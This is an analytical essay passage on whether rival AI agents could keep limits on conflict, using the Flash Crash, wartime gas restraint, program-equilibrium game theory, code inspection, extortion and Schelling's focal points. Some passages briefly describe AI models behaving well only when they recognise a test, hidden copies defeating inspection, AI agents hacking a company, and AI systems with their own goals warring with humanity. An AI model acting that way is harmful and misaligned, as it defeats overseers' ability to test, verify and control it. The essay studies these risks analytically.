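Financial markets provide a case of programs reacting to one another faster than people could follow. On 6 May 2010, in what is now called the Flash Crash, American share prices plunged and recovered in little more than half an hour. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), written by the staffs of two market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

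At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures contracts that track the S&P 500 share index. The program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, so it sold faster as other programs traded more. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very rapidly, absorbed some of the contracts at first. Other traders bought E-minis and sold shares to profit from the price difference, which spread the selling to the stock market.

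The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45. At 2:45:28 buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the market, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds, though traders could still enter, change or cancel orders. Trading resumed at 2:45:33 with the same kind of auction that starts each trading day. Prices steadied, and the E-mini soon began to recover.

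Many individual shares went on falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those securities' 2:40 levels. By 3:08 the E-mini had almost returned to its level before the drop.

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examined E-mini transactions on the day of the crash and the three days before, and found that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. Together with slower intermediaries, they never held more than 6,000 contracts net, far too few to absorb an order for 75,000. Their programs kept following rules that had been adequate on ordinary days. An AI agent whose rule for replying to attacks had passed every test could fail in the same way. Hammond and colleagues cite the work on this crash when they warn that errors that are acceptable in a single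 agent could compound in a network of agents.

In a conflict between AI systems, as in the crash, each program would react to the others' actions, and harm could build up without anyone intending it. Understanding what happened would also take far longer than the events themselves. According to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, the preliminary findings were released on 18 May and the final ones on 30 September. Even with detailed records, regulators took nearly five months to publish a full explanation of half an hour of trading.

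The crash is a hopeful example, but it differs from conflict in ways that limit what it can prove. The traders wanted profit and were not trying to punish one another. The losses were partly reversible because prices recovered and the exchanges cancelled some of the trades, whereas no one can undo the destruction of a power station. Most importantly, the exchange had authority over everyone in its market and could stop them all at once. Rival AI systems would have no such authority over them, and a pause that only one of them observed would give the other five seconds to act unopposed.

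The evidence that the pause helped also comes from a single event. Prices steadied right after the pause, which fits with buyers needing a moment to return, but nobody can tell how the market would have behaved without it.

### Delays, smaller replies and human approval

After the crash, regulators chose longer pauses. CNN's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes rules, approved that June, under which exchanges stop trading in a share for five minutes if its price has moved by 10 per cent in the previous five. Programs can submit new orders within a five-second pause, but five minutes also gives a person time to look at a screen and telephone someone. Designers could build a similar delay into an AI agent's power to retaliate, long enough for a second, independent check.

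In the Second World War, a soldier who smelled gas put on his mask without asking anyone, while governments and high commands decided whether to reply with gas. An AI system could divide its decisions in the same way. It could block traffic, disconnect machines and move data within milliseconds, but wait before doing anything that harms the rival. A mistaken defensive step would cause the system's owner some inconvenience, but it would give the rival no reason to retaliate as long as it didn't look like preparation for an attack.

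A reply smaller than the provocation also limits the damage from a mistake. If each side answers with 80 per cent of the harm it received, an accident that does 1 unit of damage leads to replies of 0.8, 0.64 and so on, and the total never exceeds 5 units. If each side answers with 125 per cent, the tenth reply is more than nine times the size of the accident, and at one reply a second that takes ten seconds. Britain's reply to the stray raid on London was far above 125 per cent. Replies also have to be small enough to allow for misjudgment. If both sides overestimate the harm they suffer by a quarter, a reply meant to be 80 per cent becomes a full reply, and the exchange never dies down.

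A smaller reply deters less, but it is often still enough to prevent an attack. In the earlier example, first use gains the attacker 10 and does 40 of damage. A reply of 80 per cent would do 32 of damage to the attacker, for an expected loss of about 22, roughly twice the gain. Smaller replies can work because destructive attacks usually hurt the victim more than they help the attacker. Where the attacker gains nearly as much as the victim loses, as in a theft, a reduced reply may be too weak.

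Requiring human approval would restore something like the wartime arrangement, including the chance that someone refuses. Hammond and colleagues list keeping humans in the loop as one way to deal with rigid or mistaken commitments. They also expect autonomous agents to have a competitive advantage over systems with humans in the loop, so owners will face pressure to remove the human, especially if they think a rival has already done so. Approval can also become a formality. An officer who has dismissed 36 false alarms in a year may dismiss the real one, and an officer with thirty seconds to decide will probably accept whatever the machine recommends.

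The serious objection to all these remedies except smaller replies is that a side that waits may lose the means to reply. Legro calls this the "use-'em-or-lose-'em" dilemma, and it was largely absent from gas warfare. It could be acute between AI systems, because an attacker that gets into a rival's computers might disable the agent that would have retaliated.

The reprisal inequality shows how much delay a side can risk. In the earlier example, the chance s that the means of reply survive was 0.9. With the other numbers unchanged, deterrence holds as long as s stays above about 0.33, so a side could accept a large drop in s in return for time to check. If the gain from first use rises from 10 to 25, s has to stay above 0.82, and almost any delay is too risky. A side can therefore wait if first use gains little, or if it keeps some means of reply where a first strike can't reach them. Building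 such a reserve does more for restraint than reacting faster, because a side that can still reply a week later has time to check first.

The condition of time and control does not carry over from the war by default, because the wartime powers were slow without trying and AI rivals would have to build in delay. Governments that use AI agents can do so by requiring approval for reprisals and protecting a reserve to reply with. If they do, the condition can hold about as well as it did for gas. An agent acting on its own goals has no cabinet to consult, but it would have its own reasons to avoid a war over a false alarm and could choose to wait. For either kind of agent, the condition fails if a first strike could destroy the means of reply within seconds. Faster reactions would then make mistakes more frequent without making the victim safe.

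## Does being able to read a rival's code make restraint firmer?

When Germany promised in 1939 not to use gas first, nobody in London could look inside the German high command to check whether it was sincere. Berlin had the same difficulty with Churchill's threat of 1942. Governments that cannot verify each other's intentions judge promises and threats by how much the other side would lose by going back on them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could reassure its rivals about powerful AI. It discusses staking a reputation on a public promise and accepting some sacrifice to show resolve, such as mobilising troops. Patell and Guest think such signals weaken if AI gives one side overwhelming power, because an aggressive state could feign restraint, wait, and break its word once the consequences seemed minor.

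An AI agent is a program, and its owner could show it to a rival. The rival might then learn whether the agent would keep a limit and whether it would retaliate against a breach. If so, the rival would no longer have to guess w, the chance in the reprisal inequality that a victim decides to reply.

### Programs that read each other

Suppose two rival agents must each decide once, at the same moment, whether to keep a limit or strike. If both keep it, each gets 2. If both strike, each gets 0. If only one strikes, it gets 3 and its victim gets −1. Each does better by striking whatever the other does (3 against 2, or 0 against −1), so two agents that decide separately both strike and get 0. This is the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, in which keeping the limit is called cooperating and striking is called defecting. Fear of retaliation in later rounds can restrain players in a repeated game, but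 this game has only one round, which makes it a fair model of the knockout blow that worried Brodie.

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed that each player, instead of choosing an action, submit a program that reads the other's source code before it acts. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player would gain by replacing only its own program. Two programs that always defect are still an equilibrium, but some pairs that cooperate are now equilibria too.

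The simplest cooperative program, CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Two CliqueBots get 2 each. A player who replaces its CliqueBot with anything else meets a rival that defects, so it gets 0 at best and has no reason to switch. The punishment comes at the same time as the breach, so neither player needs to survive a first strike to deter it.

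The promise has to be conditional for this to work. A player who publicly binds itself to cooperate whatever happens only invites the other to defect and take 3. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a 2020 research agenda, presents the Prisoner's Dilemma as a case that conditional commitments can solve and unconditional ones can't.

CliqueBot is also very brittle. An extra space in the rival's code, or a translation into another programming language, is enough to make it defect against a program that behaves exactly as it does. Enemies who build their systems separately and in secret will not produce identical text. They could agree on a text beforehand, but that would be a treaty, and if they could negotiate one they would already have solved much of the problem. (Agents that really are near-copies of one another raise separate questions, which come up later.)

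### Cooperation by proof

A better program would respond to what its rival will do, regardless of how the rival is written. In 2014 Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano and others described one called FairBot. It cooperates if it finds a formal proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. The proof has to be in a fixed logical system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. Arithmetic can express claims about what a program will do because programs and proofs can be coded as numbers. If the system proves only true claims, no rival can exploit FairBot, because FairBot cooperates only when it has a proof that the rival will too.

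Two FairBots cooperate when they meet. This is less obvious, because each program's search for a proof depends on the other's, and one might expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect. They cooperate because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let B be the sentence "both FairBots cooperate".

1. Suppose B has a proof. Each FairBot eventually finds the proof it needs and cooperates, so B is true.
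2. That argument concerns only what two programs do if a search succeeds, so the logical system can carry it out itself. The system therefore proves "if B has a proof, then B".
3. Löb showed that a system which proves a sentence of this form also proves B.
4. So B does have a proof. Both programs find what they need and cooperate.

The premise of Löb's result is harder to prove than it may look, because a consistent system can't prove "if this sentence has a proof, it is true" about every sentence. If it proved this about 0 = 1, then by Löb's result it would also prove 0 = 1.

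Löb's own argument uses a sentence K that refers to itself: "if K has a proof, then B". Suppose K has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it proves both K and that K has a proof, and from these it derives B. So if K has a proof, B has one too. The FairBots already guarantee that if B has a proof, B is true. Together these give "if K has a proof, then B", which is K itself. The system can carry out all these steps, so K has a proof, and B follows.

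A real program can't search through proofs forever. Andrew Critch proved a version of the theorem for programs that check only proofs up to some length k, and two such programs cooperate once k is large enough. No one yet knows how large k must be for any particular pair, and Levine (2026) poses this to mathematicians as an open problem in *Math for AI Safety*.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough check of this theory. It sets out the theory in about 159,000 lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. AI agents wrote most of the code over two months, but this doesn't make the proofs less reliable, because a small trusted program verifies every step.

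Specialists can misjudge what a program will do even when it is only a few lines long and they have its full text. In 2022, Critch and two colleagues described a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, you will defect". They expected it to cooperate with a program that always cooperates, but Duclaux and colleagues proved that, given a long enough search, it defects against everything. The quoted statement is true whenever the program itself defects, so a proof that it will defect is enough to make it defect, and Löb's theorem shows that such a proof exists.

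They also worked out what happens when a version of FairBot with a limited search, which defects unless it can prove that the other program will cooperate, meets a program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other and every proof into a proof of the same length, so either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, FairBot would cooperate with a program that defects, which it never does. So both fail, FairBot defects, and the other program cooperates and loses. A government that trusts its rival unless it can prove the rival will defect therefore loses to one that defects unless it can prove the rival will cooperate, even though each can read the other's rules.

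FairBot can also refuse to cooperate with a rival that would have cooperated. Suppose the rival cooperates only because it searched for evidence against FairBot and found none. To predict this, FairBot needs a proof that the search fails, and that proof may be longer than any FairBot will consider. Whether the proof is always too long depends on an unsolved problem in logic.

### Seeing part of the program

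Enemies will rarely see all of each other's code, so Duclaux and colleagues gave each program only a probability estimate of which program it faced, out of a known list of eight. With the payoffs given above and everything visible, the game had fully cooperative equilibria, fully hostile ones, and a mixed one in which both players cooperate 11 times in 18. When they simulated populations in which better-scoring programs spread, every population ended in full cooperation.

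They then varied two quantities. Transparency, from 0 to 1, is the share of a program's uncertainty about its rival's identity that its information removes. Caution is how probable it must be that the rival is worth cooperating with before a program cooperates. At each level of caution, full cooperation became possible abruptly at a threshold of transparency and remained possible above it. At a caution of 0.5, a transparency of 0.14 was enough when the information came from the rival's behaviour, and 0.07 when it came from its code. At a caution of 0.8, with information from behaviour, cooperation was impossible at a transparency of 0.47 and possible at 0.48. At a caution of 1, cooperation required complete transparency.

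How cautious an agent should be depends on how much a mistake would hurt it. Suppose two agents that distrust each other both strike and get 0, while mutual restraint gives each of them 2 and an unanswered strike leaves the victim with −1. If a rival keeps the limit with probability p, trusting it has an expected payoff of 2p − (1 − p), which is positive when p exceeds a third. If an unanswered strike left the victim with −18 instead, p would have to exceed 0.9. The more destructive the weapon, the closer the agents come to needing to read each other's whole program, and the less partial inspection helps.

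The thresholds probably mean little outside the experiment, since real rivals have no agreed list of eight programs. A general result in the same work matters more. If each player can always swap its program for one that behaves differently but looks the same to the rival, the only stable outcomes in which players don't randomise are those of the game without code-reading, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means that both strike.

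### Language models as readers

Few real programs come with proofs, so an agent would more likely read a rival's code the way a programmer does. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well language models do this. They took 239 programs from a public library of strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked each model whether a program would cooperate in all ten rounds against a rival that always cooperates. Then they ran the programs to check the models' answers.

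The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6 per cent of the time. Its accuracy was 88.0 per cent with comments and descriptive names removed, and 84.2 per cent with every name in the code replaced by a meaningless string, so it was mostly following the logic. Weaker models needed prompting to reason step by step, which raised Mistral Small's accuracy from 40.2 to 79.7 per cent. Programs that made random choices were harder for all the models.

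Models have become much better at code since then, so these figures are a poor guide to how well the best models of 2026 can read it. But the test was also easy, because the programs were short and nobody had written them to fool the reader. If errors were equally common for peaceful and hostile rivals, an agent with o4-mini's accuracy would mistake about one in eight peaceful rivals for hostile ones.

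In a second experiment, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs that played each other for ten rounds, then rewrote them nine times, each time after seeing the rival's previous version. Some copies were told to maximise their score, others to do so without deceiving anyone, and others to deceive where it helped. Only the copies told to deceive used feints often, yet they did not substantially outscore their opponents. The honest copies lost moderately to the other two types. In simulated evolution, a population of honest players and a population of deceivers were each stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in a more complicated game about collecting coins, the pure score-maximisers displaced both other types.

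The programs examined their rivals' code most in the first round of writing and much less afterwards, as the agents came to rely on the record of earlier play. Relying on that record suits a long rivalry, but if the first attack is a knockout blow, there is no earlier play to learn from.

### What an inspector would need

Reading a rival's code is useful only if the rival is actually running that code. Chip makers have partly solved this problem with the trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor meant to keep even the machine's owner from reading or altering what runs there. The chip can also send a signed statement of which code it is running, a process called remote attestation. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) lists versions from Intel, AMD and ARM, and cites tests on one generation of Nvidia chips in which the protection reduced performance by less than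 7 per cent. It also lists attacks that extract secrets by watching a chip's timing or its use of memory. Of everything an inspector needs, this technology is the closest to ready in 2026, and it may already be good enough for two companies that distrust each other. Enemies have a harder problem, because a chip's owner can take its time attacking the chip, and the other side has to trust the manufacturer's signature.

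Attestation also covers only the machine that provides it, so it cannot show that a state has no other machines. A state could show its rival a sealed agent that keeps to every limit while an unsealed copy elsewhere prepares an attack. By Duclaux and colleagues' result, this kind of deviation makes reading the code useless. To rule out hidden copies, inspectors would need something like an inventory of every large computer a rival controls, and no hostile powers have accepted anything of the kind. Schlegel and Sun also cite hidden copies as the reason nobody would believe a program that promised to forget something.

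The condition furthest from being met is that the code be intelligible. The most capable AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on enormous numbers of numerical weights set during training. One agent can't simply read another's weights, because feeding one network into another takes far too much computing and many different sets of weights can produce the same behaviour (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*). Even for ordinary programs, no general method can decide what an arbitrary one will do. FairBot avoids that obstacle only by defecting whenever it fails to find a proof that its opponent will cooperate, so two FairBot-like agents built on neural networks would probably attack each other.

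Engineers can't read a model much better than rivals can. According to Levine, they often can't follow its thinking except by reading the text it writes while it reasons. Investigators relied on such text after AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, but newer models increasingly reason without writing anything down. An inspector could test the model instead, but a model that can recognize a test may behave well only during the test.

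Lin and colleagues had language models write their strategies as readable code and improve it in response to the opponent's code. This worked in simple coordination games and in a small simulated world where agents gather food together. A government could similarly hand the decision to strike to a short program, seal it in attested hardware and let its rival read it. The rival would still have to believe that nothing else could launch an attack.

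Any promise in code also has to last. Patell and Guest point out that a state's intentions change when its leaders do, and a new government could replace the program. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) discusses devices that would make replacement harder, such as smart contracts, programs on a shared ledger that execute automatically. Agents could use them to promise not to build systems beyond some level of capability as long as others do the same. But the paper acknowledges that users may find ways round such devices, and that many agreements depend on someone honestly reporting facts about the outside world.

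### When looking ends restraint

Even when an inspector has everything it needs, inspection can weaken restraint, because some restraint depends on mistakes. Germany refrained from using its nerve agents partly because it feared the Allies had them too, and an honest inspection would have shown Hitler that they did not.

In the earlier example of the reprisal inequality, the attacker holds back because the victim has a 0.8 chance of choosing to retaliate. Suppose the 0.8 means that eight victims in ten would certainly retaliate and two never would. An attacker that can't tell them apart leaves all ten alone, but one that can read their code attacks the two that would never retaliate.

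A weak side could refuse inspection, but its refusal may reveal its weakness. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) analyses a game in which an AI knows whether a defender is strong or weak and can publish proof of it. When the defender is strong, the AI benefits from publishing because the attacker then stays away, so an attacker that sees no proof can suspect weakness. The defender can end up worse off than if the AI had known nothing, and would do better if the AI could commit beforehand to staying silent in both cases. A government could similarly refuse every inspection, including those that would help it.

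Agents might also predict one another by simulation, running a copy of the rival's program and watching what it does. Two agents that each simulate the other would never finish, since each copy would start another, so designers have each act without simulating some small fraction of the time. Simulation needs no proofs, and it might work on a neural network that nobody can interpret. But in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) prove that it is, in general, computationally intractable to decide whether simulation gives a game an outcome better for both players than any it had before.

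Being able to simulate a rival can also expose an agent to threats that would otherwise fail. Suppose agents A and B both want a disputed data centre, and they will wreck it if both try to seize it. B can simulate A, but A can't simulate B. A's designers program it to seize the centre whatever B does. B runs the simulation, sees that A won't give way, and stays out. If B couldn't simulate A, A's commitment wouldn't affect B's choice, and A would have to worry that both would try to seize the centre. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how threats work, reports this argument, in which the worse predictor gains something like a first-mover advantage.

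Inspecting a rival's code helps when a conflict arises because each side misjudges the other. Suppose two agents dispute an asset worth 100, and fighting would cost each of them 20. If each believes it has a 75 per cent chance of winning, each expects 55 from a fight, and no division of the 100 gives both of them that much. If they learn that the true odds are 60 to 40, they expect 40 and 20 from a fight, and many divisions would leave both better off. They don't share what they know because each fears the other will use the information to fight more effectively.

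DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, study agents that can make disclosure conditional. For example, an agent's program might reveal its strength only to a program that is bound to reveal its own and settle accordingly. They prove that, under certain conditions, such agents can reach outcomes that nobody could improve on even if all the private facts were known, and they show how to build this conditional disclosure into programs that read each other. Schlegel and Sun's sealed hardware could also help by letting a program inspect a rival's secrets, report a single verdict, and delete everything else.

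Conditional disclosure lets agents share information when both gain by it, but a side protected by its enemy's mistake would choose not to share. It would therefore not have made the Allies want to correct Germany's error. It also assumes that the agents can already make binding commitments.

### The same device serves an extortionist

An agent that can bind itself to a reprisal can also bind itself to other kinds of harm, including extortion. A deterrent threat, such as "if you use gas, we will use gas", is meant to stop the other side from doing something harmful, while an extortionate threat, such as "give us the port, or we will use gas", is meant to obtain a concession. Both are rules of the form "if you do X, I will hurt you", so a device that makes one believable does the same for the other.

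*Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example in which Alice and Bob have 10,000 dollars each. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money and costs her 500 dollars to press, and she demands 1,000 dollars for not pressing it. If Bob refuses, pressing the button gains her nothing, so he may doubt that she would. On the money alone, he should pay if he thinks the chance that she would is above one in ten. If a sealed program controls the button instead and presses it unless the money arrives, Bob can read the program and see that the chance is 1, so he loses less money by paying.

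A threat to retaliate with gas has the same weakness, since retaliating undoes none of the damage. The remedy is also the same: the potential victim binds itself in advance to retaliate.

If Alice's program will carry out the threat, she loses 500 dollars whenever Bob refuses, so the demand is worth making only if she thinks the chance that he will pay is more than one in three. Suppose Bob also has a button, which destroys 2,000 dollars of hers and costs him 1,000, and he is certain to press it if she presses hers. Carrying out her threat would now cost her 2,500 dollars, so she would need to be more than 71 per cent sure that he will pay. The ability to retaliate therefore discourages extortion as well as first use, provided the victim's commitment is as firm as the extortionist's.

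Whether a threat is deterrence or extortion depends on what would have happened without it, and the parties may disagree about that. Suppose a state warns its rival to stop AI research at a certain point or have a data centre sabotaged. The first state believes it is deterring a danger, while the rival, which had always intended to continue, regards the demand as extortion. *Factors of extortion scenarios* acknowledges that the "default option" its definitions rely on is vague, and suggests that people accept retaliation mainly because most of them are better off in a world where it exists. Rival AI systems with few interests in common may not have even that basis for agreement.

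### Committing first, and refusing to pay

If a visible commitment changes what a rival does, each side has a reason to commit first. If Alice's program locks in first, Bob reads it and pays. If Bob's program locks in first with a rule never to pay, Alice reads it and has nothing to gain from a threat. If both programs lock in before either side has read the other's, she loses 500 dollars and he loses 10,000, which neither wanted. People who study such conflicts call this a commitment race. It would reward agents for binding themselves early, when they know least about what they are committing to.

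Being able to read a rival's code doesn't settle which side gives in. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers agents that can simulate each other perfectly and finds no obvious solution, since it is as plausible that the threatener commits and the victim yields as that the victim refuses and the threatener gives up. A reader commenting on a companion essay, *Research priorities for preventing threats*, adds that a threatener can commit itself by not reading the victim's code. If Alice threatens Bob and her program never reads his code, his commitment not to pay can't influence it, and Bob can do the same to her.

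*Boomerang*, a protocol described on an online forum, is meant to slow the race down by keeping each commitment revocable for a fixed period. When the period ends, each agent either makes its commitment binding or withdraws it, and can make that choice depend on what the others decide. Like a pause before a reprisal, the delay gives agents a chance to withdraw conflicting commitments before they do harm. But every agent has to use the protocol, and one that expects to win the race has little reason to join. Hammond and colleagues recommend looking for ways to establish trust without commitment devices, because such devices might be misused.

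The other common proposal is that an agent should refuse to give in to extortion. If threateners can predict the refusal, they gain nothing by making threats. Giving in also does harm beyond the loss of the sum demanded, because it encourages the next extortionist. This is the reasoning behind the American policy of not paying ransoms to terrorists.

The policy is expensive when it fails. In the example, refusing costs Bob 10,000 dollars each time Alice carries out the threat, and paying costs him 1,000. Leaving aside the encouragement that paying gives to others, refusal is better only if it prevents more than nine threats in ten. It will prevent few of them if the threateners have committed already, or don't look. (Designers might also give an agent a harmless surrogate goal for threats to aim at, a remedy that belongs with the question of what rival systems could threaten.)

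A deeper objection is that an agent that never yields to threats can't be deterred either. The reprisal inequality assumes that an attacker gives weight to what the victim would do in return. A system that ignored all threats would also ignore "if you use gas, we will use gas", so the threat of reprisal would no longer protect the limit. The rule therefore has to exempt deterrent threats, which requires telling them apart from extortion. The data centre example shows how differently two enemies can draw that line, and an agent could also describe every demand it made as deterrence.

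Readable code doesn't make restraint firmer for the rival systems that exist in 2026. They are neural networks whose behaviour nobody can reliably predict from their weights, so a rival has to judge their promises much as London judged Berlin's. If short, sealed programs someday decide whether to strike, and their owners can show that nothing else could make that decision, inspection could protect a limit even against a knockout blow, which fear of a later reprisal can't do. Inspection would help two sides that are both able and willing to reply, but it would hurt a side that relies on bluff. The owners would also need to agree on which threats their programs should respond to before letting the programs bind themselves, because a system built to make reprisals certain would make extortion effective.

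## Can many parties keep one limit and tell who broke it?

An agent that can read its rival's program still needs to know which acts the rival has promised to avoid. In 1939 everybody understood "no gas", and when gas was used on a European battlefield there were few suspects, because two blocs were fighting and only a handful of governments had stocks. Rival AI systems may have neither advantage. They have no limit that is as familiar, there may be dozens of them, and an attack over a computer network doesn't carry identifying markings as a military aircraft does.

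### Why "no gas" was easier to keep than "some gas"

Enemies who can't talk can still settle on the same rule if something in their situation stands out to both. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, calls this a focal point. Two people who have to divide 100 dollars without communicating can both choose fifty each. Two commanders who need somewhere to stop may both stop at a river because it is the obvious place.

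The belligerents could have allowed gas only against soldiers, only in defence, or only after a warning, and Schelling grants that some of these rules might have been fairer. But each side could only guess which rule the other had in mind, and a failed first attempt might have ruined the chance of any rule. "No gas" was almost the only rule that each could expect the other to think of. Schelling concludes that a limit reached without full negotiation must differ in kind from the alternatives, because the parties can't coordinate on a point along a scale.

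Other limits of the period fit this pattern. In the Korean War a river marked the northern boundary, and both sides could tell atomic weapons from all others. Schelling thought a cap on the size of atomic bombs would have been much harder to keep. The United States gave the French equipment for their war in Indochina but sent no people. It could have added air support and made clear that it would go no further than aircraft, but not that it would stop at a certain number of them.

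Simplicity also helps a limit last. In *Arms and Influence*, which Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) reprints in extracts, Schelling asks why a country that allowed itself ten nuclear weapons would not allow itself eleven, or a hundred. A commander who has hit an airfield will soon find a bridge that is almost as tempting. In the earlier book, he says that a belligerent may accept a limited defeat and still keep the rules, because nobody can be sure of finding new ones in time to stop the war from spreading.

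Schelling describes the understanding about gas as enforceable only by the threat of reciprocal use. A reply in kind hurts the offender and shows what the punishment is for. He writes that if the Soviet Union restricted the travel of American diplomats, Americans would think first of restricting Soviet diplomats, not of retaliating over fisheries. Some victims cannot reply in kind. When the United States bombed North Vietnam in 1965, the North Vietnamese could do nothing similar to the United States. Schelling pointed out that the campaign therefore gave no idea how such a war would go between two sides that could bomb each other.

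### A war between AI systems and people

The philosopher Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies this reasoning to a war between humanity and AI systems that have goals of their own and roughly human-level power. He treats the choice between limited and total war as a game, with these illustrative payoffs for the side choosing the row:

| | Rival fights a limited war | Rival fights a total war |
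|---|---|---|
| Fight a limited war | 0.4 | 0 |
| Fight a total war | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The other side faces the same payoffs. It does better with restraint if its rival is restrained (0.4 versus 0.3) and with total war if its rival is not (0.1 versus 0). Each side therefore wants to match the other, so mutual restraint and mutual total war are both stable.

Let p be one side's estimate of the chance that the other will hold back. Restraint is then worth 0.4p on average, and total war is worth 0.3p + 0.1(1 − p), or 0.1 + 0.2p, so restraint is better only if p is above one half. At p = 0.6, restraint is worth 0.24 and total war 0.22; at p = 0.4, the figures are 0.16 and 0.18. A recognisable limit matters because it raises p. If both governments know that "no gas" is the obvious rule, and each knows that the other knows it, both can put p well above one half without communicating.

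The threshold depends heavily on the 0.3 payoff for total war against a restrained rival. If that payoff were 0.38, p would have to exceed 0.83. If it were more than 0.4, the game would be a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which no degree of trust is enough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use a Prisoner's Dilemma to set out a view they reject, that countries must race one another to build highly capable AI. Each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a country that races alone gets 4 and leaves its rival with 0. A plain limit can solve Goldstein's game but not this one. Gas was closer to Goldstein's game because using it first gained little, while a knockout blow would be closer to the Prisoner's Dilemma.

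Goldstein worries that nothing would raise p in a war between AI systems and humanity. He draws on another of Schelling's remarks, that it matters whether a limit applies to both sides, so that the victim of a breach can take an equivalent step. Human armies spare civilians partly because the enemy can reach their own civilians. A general-purpose AI system might be able to fight whenever it chose, so there may be no AI civilians whose safety people could offer in exchange for their own. AI systems may also have no cities or farmland, and their data centres may stand inside human cities, where people could not attack them without killing other people. Limits on the familiar classes of weapon would not apply equally either, since germs and gas do nothing to software. There would also be no Geneva convention or record of earlier behaviour to go by.

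He is right that no ready-made lines exist, but the demand for symmetry seems too strict. In Korea the United States did not bomb across the Yalu River into China and did not use nuclear weapons. Its enemies did not attack American ships at sea, except from the shore, or the bases in Japan. Those restraints were unlike in detail, and the two sides still kept them together. Goldstein's own remedies would create similar exchanges. People could publish a list that matches each human city to a cluster of computers, keep civilian AI systems clearly apart from military ones, or give AI systems a territory, for which he suggests Antarctica. The weak point of a matched list is that the AI would have to value the cluster somewhat as people value the city. (What such a system would hate to lose, which might include simulated minds, is a question of its own.)

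### When both sides are AI systems

Most of Goldstein's argument rests on the difference between the two parties, so much of it no longer applies when both are AI systems. Each has stored weights, chips and a supply of electricity, and each can retaliate roughly in kind. Systems that act for states also have those states' cities and borders at stake. The lack of a track record is still a problem, as are data centres in the middle of towns and the unclear line between civilian and military software.

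A limit may also protect one side more than the other, as the submarine rules protected Britain more than Germany. If one system ran in three huge data centres and its rival on rented machines in forty countries, a rule against attacking data centres would protect the first much more. Schelling thought a biased rule could still work, since it may be the only one both sides can coordinate on. But a side with little to lose from a breach has less reason to keep the rule.

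AI systems could also talk to each other. The limit on gas had to be one that each side could guess, whereas two AI agents could exchange thousands of drafts in an afternoon and define "some gas" as precisely as they liked. Schelling thought open negotiation was difficult too, because it offers too many options and too many wordings that favour somebody. A standard contract helps by removing choices. His example is the Red Cross code on prisoners, open cities and the marking of hospitals, whose details were ready before the Second World War. Enemies followed it to a remarkable extent, mostly, he thought, for the sake of reciprocity.

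One side may also refuse to discuss limits because it relies on its rival's fear that any war would become total. The other side can still announce a rule. Schelling imagines a parachutist who remarks, before anything has gone wrong, that if he ever had to find somebody on the ground he would head for the highest hill. His companion may dislike climbing, but if they have to jump, both will go to the hill because nobody proposed anywhere else. Announcing a rule this way could work between two AI rivals, but it works badly among fifty, because each may have announced a different rule.

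A simple limit also helps a victim recognise a breach, which talking doesn't do. Two agents can agree on detailed definitions and still dispute whether they cover a particular intrusion, much as historians dispute whether Rotterdam was a defended city.

### Power grids, stored weights and data centres

Everybody knows what a power grid is, and every state has one, so the victim of an attack on its grid could reply in kind. Blackouts are also easy to notice, but storms and worn-out equipment cause them too. An intruder who has entered a grid's control system but done nothing yet has crossed some line, though not obviously the one against attacking grids. The parties would also have to agree in advance whether the rule covers a strike on a substation that feeds only a rival's data centre.

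A rule against altering or deleting a rival's stored weights is closer to "no gas", because the file is either intact or it isn't. The owner can check by computing a fingerprint of the file, a short number that in practice changes if any digit of the file changes, and comparing it with an earlier one. Outsiders can check too if they received the fingerprint beforehand and can see the file. But the rule doesn't cover copying. Copying leaves the file unchanged, so a ban on it is just as easy to state but much harder to police. An attacker could also defeat the rival without breaking the rule, by shutting down every machine it runs on.

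A ban on physical attacks against data centres is the clearest limit, because a building has clear boundaries and satellites can see the wreckage. But military and civilian work may share a building, so an attacker could argue afterwards that the target was military. Rules about entering each other's networks are the least clear. Rivals spy on one another constantly, and a limit on how much they may do it has the same defect as a rule allowing "some gas". A ceiling on computing power is also a matter of degree, so Schelling's question about ten bombs or eleven applies to it, but parties may manage to keep it if they negotiate the number openly and can count each other's chips.

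Two AI rivals can therefore have a plain limit on destruction, about as plain as the one on gas if they name the protected things in advance. The condition doesn't hold for theft or intrusion, where rules would probably erode through one disputed case after another, as the limit on bombing cities did. It holds less well between AI systems and people, because a reply in kind depends on equivalent acts, and the parties would have to invent the equivalents.

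### Fifty parties

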